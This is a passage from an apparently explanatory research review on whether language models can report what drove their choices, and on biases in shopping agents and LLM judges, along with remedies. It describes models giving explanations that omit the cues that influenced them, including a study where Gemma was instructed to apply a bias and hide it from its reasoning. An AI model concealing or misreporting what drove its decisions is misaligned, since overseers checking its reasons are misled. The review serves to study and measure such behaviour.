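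None of these studies shows that a model concealed a cue. To conceal a cue, a model must have the information that the cue affected its choice and withhold it. A model without that information would also fail to mention the cue. Arcuschin and colleagues created deliberate omissions by instructing Gemma 3 27B to apply a bias and keep it out of its reasoning. Their search flagged 34 of 40 such biases, but classified them the same way as biases that a model omits without instruction.

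An explanation that honestly leaves out the cue is as much of a problem as one that deliberately does so, for someone who checks decisions by reading the reasons. To show that the omission was deliberate, an experimenter would need evidence that the model can report the cue's influence. For example, the model might name the cue in its private reasoning but leave it out of the explanation it gives the user.

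## Can a model name the attribute that weighed most in its choice?

A model that leaves a date label or an applicant's religion out of its reasons may just have been brief, or may have learned to avoid such reasons. Neither explanation applies when every attribute is an acceptable reason and the model only has to name the most important one. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, ran this test on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B. The models named the attribute that best explained their choices in 61.0% of cases, only moderately better than sensible guessing.

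### Four attributes and one answer

Each problem offered two options with four attributes, and each attribute was at a low, medium or high level. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The themes were drugs, public policy and software. In the drugs theme, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model had to pick the option that would best improve a patient's outcome over five years. The model replied with only a letter and one attribute, such as "A. Safety."

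For each model and theme, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to 4,800 choices on 400 problems, then tested it on 100 new problems. They varied the order of the options and of the attributes. Like the choice model fitted to the shopping agents' purchases, the regression adds up weighted attributes. Each attribute contributes its weight times the number of steps by which A beats B on it, and the total, plus a constant, gives the log-odds of choosing A. The fitted driver is the attribute that contributes most to the choice the regression predicts. Here is an example with invented weights and a constant of zero:

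| Attribute | Option A | Option B | Steps in A's favour | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | high | medium | +1 | 1.2 | +1.2 |
| Adherence | low | high | −2 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Safety | high | low | +2 | 0.9 | +1.8 |
| Durability | low | medium | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The contributions add up to 1.7, so the model should choose A about 85% of the time, and the fitted driver is safety. The answer "A. Efficacy." therefore counts as a mismatch, even though efficacy has the largest weight per step. The model may identify its general priorities correctly and still be wrong about what decided this pair. It may also have misread the question, which was about the most important attribute "for that choice", as one about importance in general.

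Some models seem to confuse an attribute's general importance with its effect on a particular choice. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each model to score how decisive each difference was, from 0 to 1. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B without thinking, and Ministral-3-14B with thinking, gave positive scores to 87–89% of the attributes on which the two options were tied. A tied attribute can't decide a choice, so these scores must partly reflect general importance.

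The regression predicted 80.4% of the choices on new problems. A rule that gave all four attributes equal weight predicted only 69.2%, so the models had fairly stable priorities of their own. But the attribute a model named matched the one that weighed most according to the regression only 61.0% of the time. In the separate scoring task, the attribute with the highest score matched it 61.3% of the time. On average, a model that had just made the choice was no better at identifying this attribute than one that had done the scoring task without choosing.

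### How well would guessing do?

Picking one of the four attributes at random would identify the one that weighed most 25% of the time. That baseline is too low, because any sensible reason for choosing A will be an attribute on which A is better. In the example above, A is better only on efficacy and safety, so a random guess between those two would be right half the time.

Freedman and Toni give no chance level, but their design allows an estimate. Suppose the three levels are equally likely. Each attribute then favours A, favours B or ties with equal probability, and 50 equally likely patterns include a trade-off. In 12 of them, each option has one advantage. In 24, one option has two advantages and the other has one. In 6, each has two, and in 8, one has three and the other has one. If a model always chose the option with more advantages and then named one of them at random, it would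 match the driver of that choice in

$$\frac{12\times 1+24\times\frac12+6\times\frac12+8\times\frac13}{50}\approx 59\%$$

of cases. The models sometimes chose the option with fewer advantages, which leaves fewer attributes to guess from, so the true figure is probably between 60% and 70%.

That estimate holds only when the regression predicts the choice correctly. In the other 19.6% of cases, the fitted driver is an advantage of the option the model rejected, so a sensible reason for the actual choice can't match it. This limits the match rate to about 80% and lowers the guessing rate to roughly 48–56%. The reported 61.0% is therefore closer to the guessing rate than to the maximum.

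The average hides large differences between models. The last column of the table divides the match rate by the share of choices predicted, which assumes that no matches occurred when the prediction was wrong. All figures are averages over the three themes.

| Model | Thinking | Choices predicted | Named attribute matched | Matched when choice predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | off | 87.5% | 69.5% | 79% |
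| GPT-5-mini | on | 85.5% | 78.2% | 91% |
| GPT-5-nano | off | 82.6% | 47.8% | 58% |
| GPT-5-nano | on | 80.2% | 63.5% | 79% |
| Qwen3-14B | off | 83.4% | 60.3% | 72% |
| Qwen3-14B | on | 81.5% | 69.0% | 85% |
| Ministral-3-14B | off | 77.1% | 56.3% | 73% |
| Ministral-3-14B | on | 65.3% | 43.6% | 67% |

GPT-5-mini with thinking did much better than guessing, while GPT-5-nano without thinking did no better. On the software problems, GPT-5-nano without thinking scored only 43%, well below chance. A model that kept naming the same attribute regardless of the options could score this low.

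Thinking improved the match for both GPT-5 models and Qwen in all three themes, and worsened it for Ministral in all three. Part of Ministral's decline came from its choices, which the regression predicted much less well. Its thinking version is also a separately trained model, whereas the "thinking" GPT-5 models used low instead of minimal reasoning effort. It's unclear why the match improved for the other models. Thinking might help a model recognise what influenced its choice, or it might lead the model to settle on one reason and then choose by it.

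Matches were also more common when one attribute contributed clearly more than the others. For this comparison, the researchers defined the driver by the model's actual choice. The named attribute differed from the driver in 42.0% of the quarter of responses where the top two contributions were closest, and in 11.0% of the quarter where they were furthest apart. Near-ties therefore account for some of the mismatches. But a wide gap is also more likely when the chosen option has only one advantage, and in that case a guess would be right too.

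In two control versions of the drugs theme, the researchers replaced durability with packaging symmetry or the thickness of the label's border. The models named these attributes in only 0.2–0.3% of cases, and the attributes were the fitted driver in about 1.1–1.6%. So the models weren't naming attributes at random. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, though, because any model could rule out a label's border as a poor reason to choose a drug without detecting what drove its own choice. The irrelevant attributes also hardly affected the choices, so there was little influence to report. A model that chose an option because it came first couldn't report this, because it had to name one of the four attributes.

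### Could the model be right and the regression wrong?

The regression only estimates which attribute weighed most. It assumes that the model adds up four contributions and uses the same weights every time. If a model instead rejected any drug with low safety, whatever its other merits, it could correctly name safety and still be counted as wrong.

To test this, Freedman and Toni fitted two more flexible models. One allowed a two-step difference to count for more or less than twice a one-step difference. The other estimated a separate probability for each pattern of differences, and so allowed attributes to interact. The match rate barely changed, at 60.9% and 60.5%. On the main themes, these models identified the same driver as the original regression 95.8% and 92.9% of the time. They aren't fully independent checks, though, because all three used the same choices and the second drew on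 the first where data were scarce.

Stronger evidence comes from changing the options. In three combinations of model and theme, the researchers hid one attribute at a time, or set it to medium for both options. In the 314 cases where the named attribute differed from the fitted driver, hiding the fitted driver changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the named attribute. Setting the attribute to medium changed the choice 59.6% of the time for the fitted driver and 30.6% for the named attribute. Some choices would have changed anyway because the models' answers are partly random, but that should affect both figures. The regression was therefore usually the better guide to what the choice depended on in these cases. It wasn't always right, since hiding its driver left the choice unchanged in about two fifths of them.

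In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o edit questions to remove or replace one piece of information at a time, and measured how much the tested model's answers changed, rather than fitting weights to past choices. They then correlated the size of each effect with how often the model's explanations cited that information. On questions designed to expose social bias, the correlations were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On medical questions, they were 0.50, 0.34 and 0.30, in the same order. Each set had only 30 questions, so the correlations are too uncertain to rank the models, but the explanations again only partly matched what influenced the answers.

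One medical question described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers more than any other detail, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it and always cited her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect. Mental state is a legitimate reason in medicine, so Claude can't have omitted it because it would seem like a bad reason.

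*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of people, fitted weights to estimate how much each participant rewarded features of chatbot answers, such as lists or refusals. When the researchers split each person's conversations into two random halves, the weights from the two halves correlated at only 0.02, while the reasons people reported correlated at 0.55–0.76. Someone can repeat the same wrong reason, so this consistency doesn't show that the reports were accurate, but weights that unstable can't be used to prove them wrong. The reasons also followed how well people thought an answer did on an attribute, and the measured features of the text captured those judgments poorly.

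Freedman and Toni's experiment is less vulnerable to these problems because its options state each attribute's level in words, and each regression uses thousands of choices and predicts new ones well. The objection could still apply if a model's priorities vary from run to run. The regression would then recover only their average, and the model could be right about what decided a particular run.

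### Models trained to hold known weights

Another way to address the objection is to train preferences into a model, so that researchers know roughly what an accurate report would contain. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character had random weights for five attributes, so a character might prefer low ceilings. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights.

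After training, a regression on the models' new choices gave weights that correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. This supports using regression to estimate weights, at least when preferences really are weighted sums. The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reports correlated with the weights in the models' choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Reports from the same models without this training correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the trained models' accuracy.

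Training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters whose reports the models had not seen. It also raised the correlations for preferences that no one had trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Plunkett and colleagues cite about 0.80 as the highest correlation found in people.

These results are compatible with Freedman and Toni's. With a correlation of 0.54, models can still often get the top attribute wrong. More importantly, Plunkett and colleagues compared the reports with a character's general weights, while Freedman and Toni asked what mattered most in one choice. In the drug example, a model that reported all four weights perfectly would put efficacy first, even though safety contributed most to that choice.

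Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspected. Training on the choices might also have taught the models to describe those preferences. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) credit the study with strong controls but likewise note that the reports may draw on stored self-knowledge rather than on monitoring of the decision. Someone who knows she is a vegetarian can explain her order without having noticed how she chose it. Stored knowledge may be good enough for predicting a model's future choices, but it is less useful for finding out how the model made a particular one.

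Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the training on Qwen3 models of several sizes. All of them learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its weights accurately. That model learned to apply the weights before it could describe them. At an earlier stage of training, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. At a later stage, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

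Freedman and Toni also tested a 14-billion-parameter model, which could not accurately report how much weight it gave each attribute after ordinary training. It did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. They suggest that the network has to store a preference early enough for the later steps that produce a report to use it. If so, a model could leave out the attribute that most influenced its choice because that information never reaches the part of the network that writes the answer.

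They also tested whether the choice and the report had a common cause. For each of 32 characters, they trained one model that reported accurately and one that did not, then measured how much each part of the added training contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between the two patterns was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, where 1 would mean identical patterns. This suggests that accurate reports can come from the same source as the choices. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so a score can't establish whether a particular model's reports come from that source. An accurate model with low similarity might be what they call a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through an unrelated process.

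A model can also name the right attribute by common sense, without self-knowledge. Most of the Qwen3 models described their preferences better than chance before any of this training, probably because the same common sense shaped their choices and their reports. This could also explain many of the matches in Freedman and Toni's experiment, since a model has obvious grounds both to choose a drug for its efficacy and to name efficacy as the reason. Freedman and Toni could check by asking Qwen to name the attribute behind each of GPT-5-mini's choices. If Qwen did as well as GPT-5-mini, the matches would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

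### General statements and single choices

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the general principles that models endorse with their choices in specific situations. The probability of following a principle differed between the general question and the specific cases by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it usually declined to endorse a principle.

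Many of these gaps aren't failures of self-knowledge. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, then would not have a car hit two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, but someone could consistently hold both views. GPT-4.1 also said that people put looks before money when choosing a partner. It then chose the more attractive partner when playing a man called Peter, but the richer one when playing a woman called Kate. Its first answer was about people, not its own priorities. Its explanation for Kate's choice is stronger evidence of such a failure, because it gave compatibility as the reason and left out gender, although the change from Peter to Kate had changed the choice.

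Averages over many choices can make a model's reasons look more accurate than they are for any single choice. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had 12 mostly older models choose among five hotels with randomly assigned ratings, prices and other attributes, and give a reason. The attributes a model mentioned most tended to be the ones that influenced its choices most, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85. But the models cited hotel brands far more than their tiny effect warranted. The reasons showed that ratings and prices mattered but left out the hotel's position in the list, even though being listed first helped a hotel, on average, as much as a price cut of about 12 dollars a night.

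## Does telling a model to ignore a cue, or to reason first, remove its influence?

If an agent chooses by quality and price, it should easily obey an instruction to ignore a product's position, and it should weigh price more when told that the user cares about price. In the experiments so far, models readily gave more weight to an attribute that the prompt named, but they mostly went on favouring the same positions when told not to.

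### Three prompts for a shopping agent

Allouah and colleagues repeated their shop experiment in September 2025 with three prompts. The first was the default prompt from the main experiment. In the second, they added "Do not be influenced by the position of the product" and told the agent to consider only the title or description, price, ratings, number of reviews "and perhaps tags". For the third, they added "The user is price sensitive." to the second prompt.

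The table converts the fitted weights into money, as before. Each figure is the price increase that would cancel the advantage.

| Agent | Advantage | Default | Ignore position | Ignore position, price-sensitive user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row | 105% | 80% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row | 97% | 75% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row | 40% | 23% | −3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | "Overall Pick" badge | 79% | 48% | 0% |
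| GPT-4.1 | "Overall Pick" badge | 64% | 39% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | "Overall Pick" badge | 205% | 107% | 4% |

Telling Claude and GPT-4.1 to ignore position left most of the top row's advantage in place. The paper reports no statistically significant change for either model, but Claude's change appears significant based on the paper's standard errors. The weight of the top row fell from 1.250 to 1.039, a drop of more than three standard errors if the two estimates are independent.

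The agents responded to the list of attributes that followed this instruction, so they had not simply overlooked the instruction. The weight of the review count rose by 24–35%, and the weight of the badge fell by 26–32%, possibly because the prompt qualified the badge with "perhaps". For Claude and GPT-4.1, that word may have reduced the badge's weight more than the explicit instruction reduced the weight of position, which fell by only 17% and 9% respectively.

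Mentioning price sensitivity changed the choices far more. The weight of price more than tripled for all three agents, and the badge became nearly worthless. The top row also lost most of its monetary value, but mainly because price differences mattered more. When prices were equal, being in the top row still multiplied a product's odds of selection by about 1.8 for Claude and GPT-4.1.

The results were more mixed when the products were in a plain text list. The instruction to ignore position barely changed Claude's preference for the first slot over the last (from 2.010 to 1.947) and reduced GPT-4.1's by about a third. Adding price sensitivity removed all of GPT-4.1's preference for the first slot but less than half of Claude's.

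### When one preference takes over

The price-sensitive prompt may have made the three agents too sensitive to price. For an extra 0.1 stars, they would accept a price 32–64% higher under the default prompt, but only 2–5% higher under the price-sensitive one. Some thrifty shoppers would want that, but others would pay 10% more for a better-rated washing machine, and the prompt didn't rule that out.

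Cherep and colleagues found a similar overreaction when they gave six models a sentence about the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget" or one about ratings or expert recommendations. When the sentence said the user highly valued expert recommendations, the models followed the nudge almost every time, and prices and ratings lost most of their influence. When it said the user distrusted experts, the nudge's effect nearly disappeared and sometimes reversed. Cherep and colleagues compare these profiles to categorical switches rather than fine adjustments.

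As with the supposed ranking of cues, their percentages can't show that the other attributes lost weight, because a very strong preference leaves little room for anything else to change the choice. The ACES figures avoid this problem because they are in log-odds. The weight of ratings fell by 45–75% when the prompt mentioned price sensitivity, so at least in that experiment the agents did give the other attributes less weight.

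A sentence about distrusting experts removed the effect of an endorsement, but an order to ignore position left position effects in place. One possible explanation is that an endorsement is a claim the agent reads, and the user's distrust makes that claim a poor reason to buy. Position may affect the choice without ever serving as a reason, so the instruction would have nothing to discredit. That would also fit the stocking experiment, in which shoppers denied that position could have mattered. But the two results come from different shops and mostly different models, and none of the profiles mentioned the order in which the agent viewed the products. Giving the same agent both instructions on the same pages would be a fairer comparison.

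### Warning a judge

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tried two remedies on three LLM judges, all with their default reasoning settings. In one, the prompt named and described the bias before the judge saw the answers. In the other, the judge gave a verdict as usual, then reviewed it for signs of the named bias and decided again.

For the authority test, Llama 3.3 70B added invented citations and institutions to wrong answers and left the right answers plain. For the formatting test, it added headings and typeset equations to wrong mathematical answers. In the length test, the wrong answers were longer than the right ones. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts with the standard prompt, with the warning and after the review, in that order. For position, it shows the percentage of pairs on which the judge kept its verdict after the two answers swapped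 places.

| Cue | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4 | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4 | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6 |
| Length | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6 | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8 | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6 |
| Formatting | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 |
| Position | 87.4 / 85.6 / 91.8 | 80.0 / 83.9 / 78.2 | 83.7 / 86.4 / 87.8 |

Warnings helped a lot against invented authority but hardly at all against length or formatting. For Claude and gpt-oss, this is partly because they already made few mistakes on the length and formatting tests. But Gemma chose the wrong, longer answer in almost a quarter of pairs without a warning, and did no better with one.

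In the formatting row, all three judges chose the plain, correct answer at least 91% of the time, even without help. Soumik's judges strongly preferred Markdown when the content was the same. A judge could have that preference and still rarely choose a wrong answer because of it, though Yin and colleagues tested different models from Soumik's.

Reviewing the verdict helped more broadly, except that gpt-oss became slightly less consistent when the answers swapped places. But the review did worse than the warning on invented authority for every judge. Of the 106 pairs that Claude had judged wrongly, the review fixed 28 and the warning fixed 62. According to Yin and colleagues, Claude's reviews typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still called the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

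These gains do not establish that a bias was removed, because the wrong answer always had the cue in the authority, length and formatting tests. A judge could therefore do better by penalizing citations or extra length, which would be the opposite bias. To rule this out, the tests would need pairs in which the right answer has the cue.

One of Yin and colleagues' checks gives this worry some support. They had Claude review its verdicts for "any systematic bias" without naming one. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points on the length test and 2.0 on the authority test, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 when the review named the bias. Most of the gain on these two tests therefore depended on telling the judge what to look for, although they conclude that a general review is nearly as effective as a specific one. For position, where penalising a cue can't explain the gain, the general review worked as well as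 the specific one.

### Does thinking help?

Asking a judge to reason before its verdict doesn't require knowing which cue affects it. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared small Qwen3 models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning first. They tested bias on the 4-billion-parameter version. To test for verbosity bias, they had another model lengthen the worse answer in pairs with a verifiable right answer. The judge's consistency rose from 73.86% without thinking to 83.48% with it. When the answers swapped places, it rose from 83.36% to 91.27%.

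Thinking also made the model a much better judge, which may be the whole explanation. In the notation used earlier, swapping two answers flips a verdict when the judge's preference on content, $d$, is weaker than its lean toward a slot, $b$. Thinking could reduce flips by strengthening $d$ without touching $b$. The results by category fit this account well:

| Category | Accuracy, no thinking | Accuracy, thinking | Consistency after swap, no thinking | Consistency after swap, thinking |
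|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.11% | 96.09% | 95.25% | 95.25% |
| Difficult chat | 60.09% | 78.78% | 72.81% | 80.04% |
| Safety | 84.19% | 87.70% | 88.92% | 93.38% |
| Reasoning | 77.06% | 96.08% | 76.44% | 96.40% |

Thinking raised both accuracy and consistency by about 20 points on reasoning problems, but in ordinary chat it barely changed accuracy and did not change consistency. If thinking helps mainly by letting the model find the right answer, it should help little when two answers are about equally good. That may be why GPT-5.4, even at high reasoning effort, reversed 66% of its choices between near-identical stories in Mazur's benchmark.

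Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish judgment error, where the judge lacks the knowledge or skill to assess an answer, from judgment bias, where an irrelevant feature changes the verdict. Their benchmark measures bias only on pairs that the judge got right before the researchers added the irrelevant feature. Running Qwen with and without thinking on such pairs would be a better test than comparing overall consistency. The test would still be imperfect, because a judge can be right by a narrow margin, and thinking might widen that margin.

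Giving a judge a detailed rubric sometimes works better than having it think first. On the safety questions, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge reached 95.34% accuracy with a detailed rubric and no thinking, compared with 87.70% with thinking. The rubric explained, for example, how to treat a refusal that still repeats harmful content. When the criterion is largely a policy, a judge can't work it out by reasoning about the answers, so someone has to write it down.

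### More agreement without less bias

Soumik compared several remedies on his five judges from 2025:

- A rubric asked for scores on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning.
- A step-by-step prompt asked for an analysis before the verdict.
- Order-swapping ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed.
- A combined strategy used the rubric, the analysis and the swap together.

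The table shows how often the judges agreed with people on 400 MT-Bench comparisons.

| Judge | Baseline | Swap | Rubric | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
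| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Claude's gain of 11.5 points was the largest, but it doesn't show that Claude relied less on superficial cues. Its formatting bias rose slightly under the combined strategy, from +0.68 to +0.73. Step-by-step reasoning alone was the only strategy that clearly reduced formatting bias, lowering Claude's score to +0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from +0.76 to +0.60. Both judges still strongly preferred Markdown, and Gemini's agreement with people hardly changed.

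Much or all of Claude's 7.2-point improvement with step-by-step reasoning could come from declaring fewer ties. Claude declared 98 ties in 400 comparisons with the baseline prompt, but only 14 with step-by-step reasoning. People had picked a winner in 303 of the 400. If the 84 ties that disappeared were spread evenly across the comparisons, about 64 were where people had picked a winner and about 20 were where people had also declared a tie. If Claude then picked the right winner in three quarters of the 64, it would gain 48 correct verdicts and lose 20, a net gain of 7 percentage points.

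Neither step-by-step reasoning nor the combined strategy reliably reduced verbosity bias. On the padded pairs, GPT-4o's score went from almost neutral (−0.04) to favoring the longer text, at +0.26 with reasoning and +0.28 with the combined strategy. Llama already favored the longer text at +0.44, and its score rose to +0.46 with reasoning and +0.56 with the combined strategy. Across the five judges, the score moved toward the longer text in eight of ten comparisons with the baseline. Perhaps a judge that has to write an analysis finds more to praise in a text that contains more, and the rubric's "completeness" and "depth" criteria would encourage this.

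Soumik also suggests that the combined strategy made verdicts more consistent between orders, but the tie counts are no evidence that the extra reasoning made the judges less sensitive to order. The suggestion rests on Claude having fewer ties with the combined strategy (50) than with swapping alone (131). However, 98 of Claude's verdicts were already ties before any swap, so swapping added only 33. The combined strategy gave Claude 36 more ties than step-by-step reasoning without a swap. For both Gemini models and Llama, the combined strategy produced more ties than swapping alone.

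### Why swapping lowered accuracy on LLMBar

LLMBar is a set of comparisons in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficially appealing features. On 200 of these comparisons, order-swapping lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 7.5 points, GPT-4o's by 11.1 and Llama's by 6.5. The rule for ties is enough to explain these drops.

Let $r$ be the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders, and $a$ the share it gets right only in the first order. A single run in the first order has an accuracy of $r+a$. With swapping, every disagreement between the two orders becomes a tie, which counts as wrong because one answer is always better, so accuracy is $r$. Apart from random variation between runs, swapping under this rule can never raise accuracy, and it loses $a$.

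If a coin toss settled each disagreement instead, and the judge never declared a tie itself, accuracy would be

$$r+\frac{a+c}{2}=\frac{(r+a)+(r+c)}{2}$$

which is the average of the two orders. GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time in the first order and 62.3% with swapping. If it was equally accurate in the second order, a coin toss would bring it back to 73.4%. So the 11.1 points don't mean that swapping made GPT-4o a worse judge. They are the share of its correct verdicts that it would not repeat in the other order. On MT-Bench the same rule can help, because people called 24% of those comparisons ties while most of the judges rarely did.

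The rule doesn't explain all the losses on LLMBar. Llama's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 58.5% with the rubric, which Soumik ran in only one order. Claude gained 13 points from step-by-step reasoning, which might mean that the distractions influenced it less. But if reasoning also made it declare fewer ties here, as it did on MT-Bench, that accounts for some of the gain.

### Correcting the judge or cancelling the error

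A judge that favors one slot still favors it when the answers are swapped, but averaging its log-odds over both orders cancels the preference, however large it is. Swapping is more dependable than a warning because it doesn't rely on the model following an instruction. A developer can treat a shopping agent similarly by rotating eight products through all eight positions and buying the one it picks most often, though this takes eight times as many runs.

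This only works when an experimenter can reverse the cue without changing anything else. Running a judge three times and taking a majority vote, which Soumik also tried, reduces random noise but doesn't remove a preference for Markdown that is present in every run. A panel of different judges has the same problem if they all favour Markdown. A more direct solution for formatting is to convert both answers to plain text first, as Soumik recommends, though the judge then loses any real help that the headings gave. Length is harder to deal with because shortening an answer may remove something that matters. AlpacaEval's length adjustment avoids editing the answers, but it corrects a chatbot's overall win rate, not the judge's individual verdicts.

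Training could reduce a cue's influence by changing the judge's weights. Zhou and colleagues create worse answers with a particular irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone or extra length, and train judges to reject them. They report that this reduces bias while largely preserving the judges' general ability. This raises the same doubt as the tests by Yin and colleagues, because a judge trained on examples where the feature is always on the worse answer could learn to penalise the feature. Training can also backfire. Yin and colleagues reviewed verdicts with a separate detector, which an earlier team had trained to spot four biases including position bias. The judges became less consistent after a swap in all three cases, and Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%.

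One could test whether training had removed a bias or reversed it by putting the feature on the better answer in half the test pairs. For example, a judge that had learned to ignore confident language would do equally well on both halves, but one that had learned to penalize it would reject correct answers because they were worded confidently.
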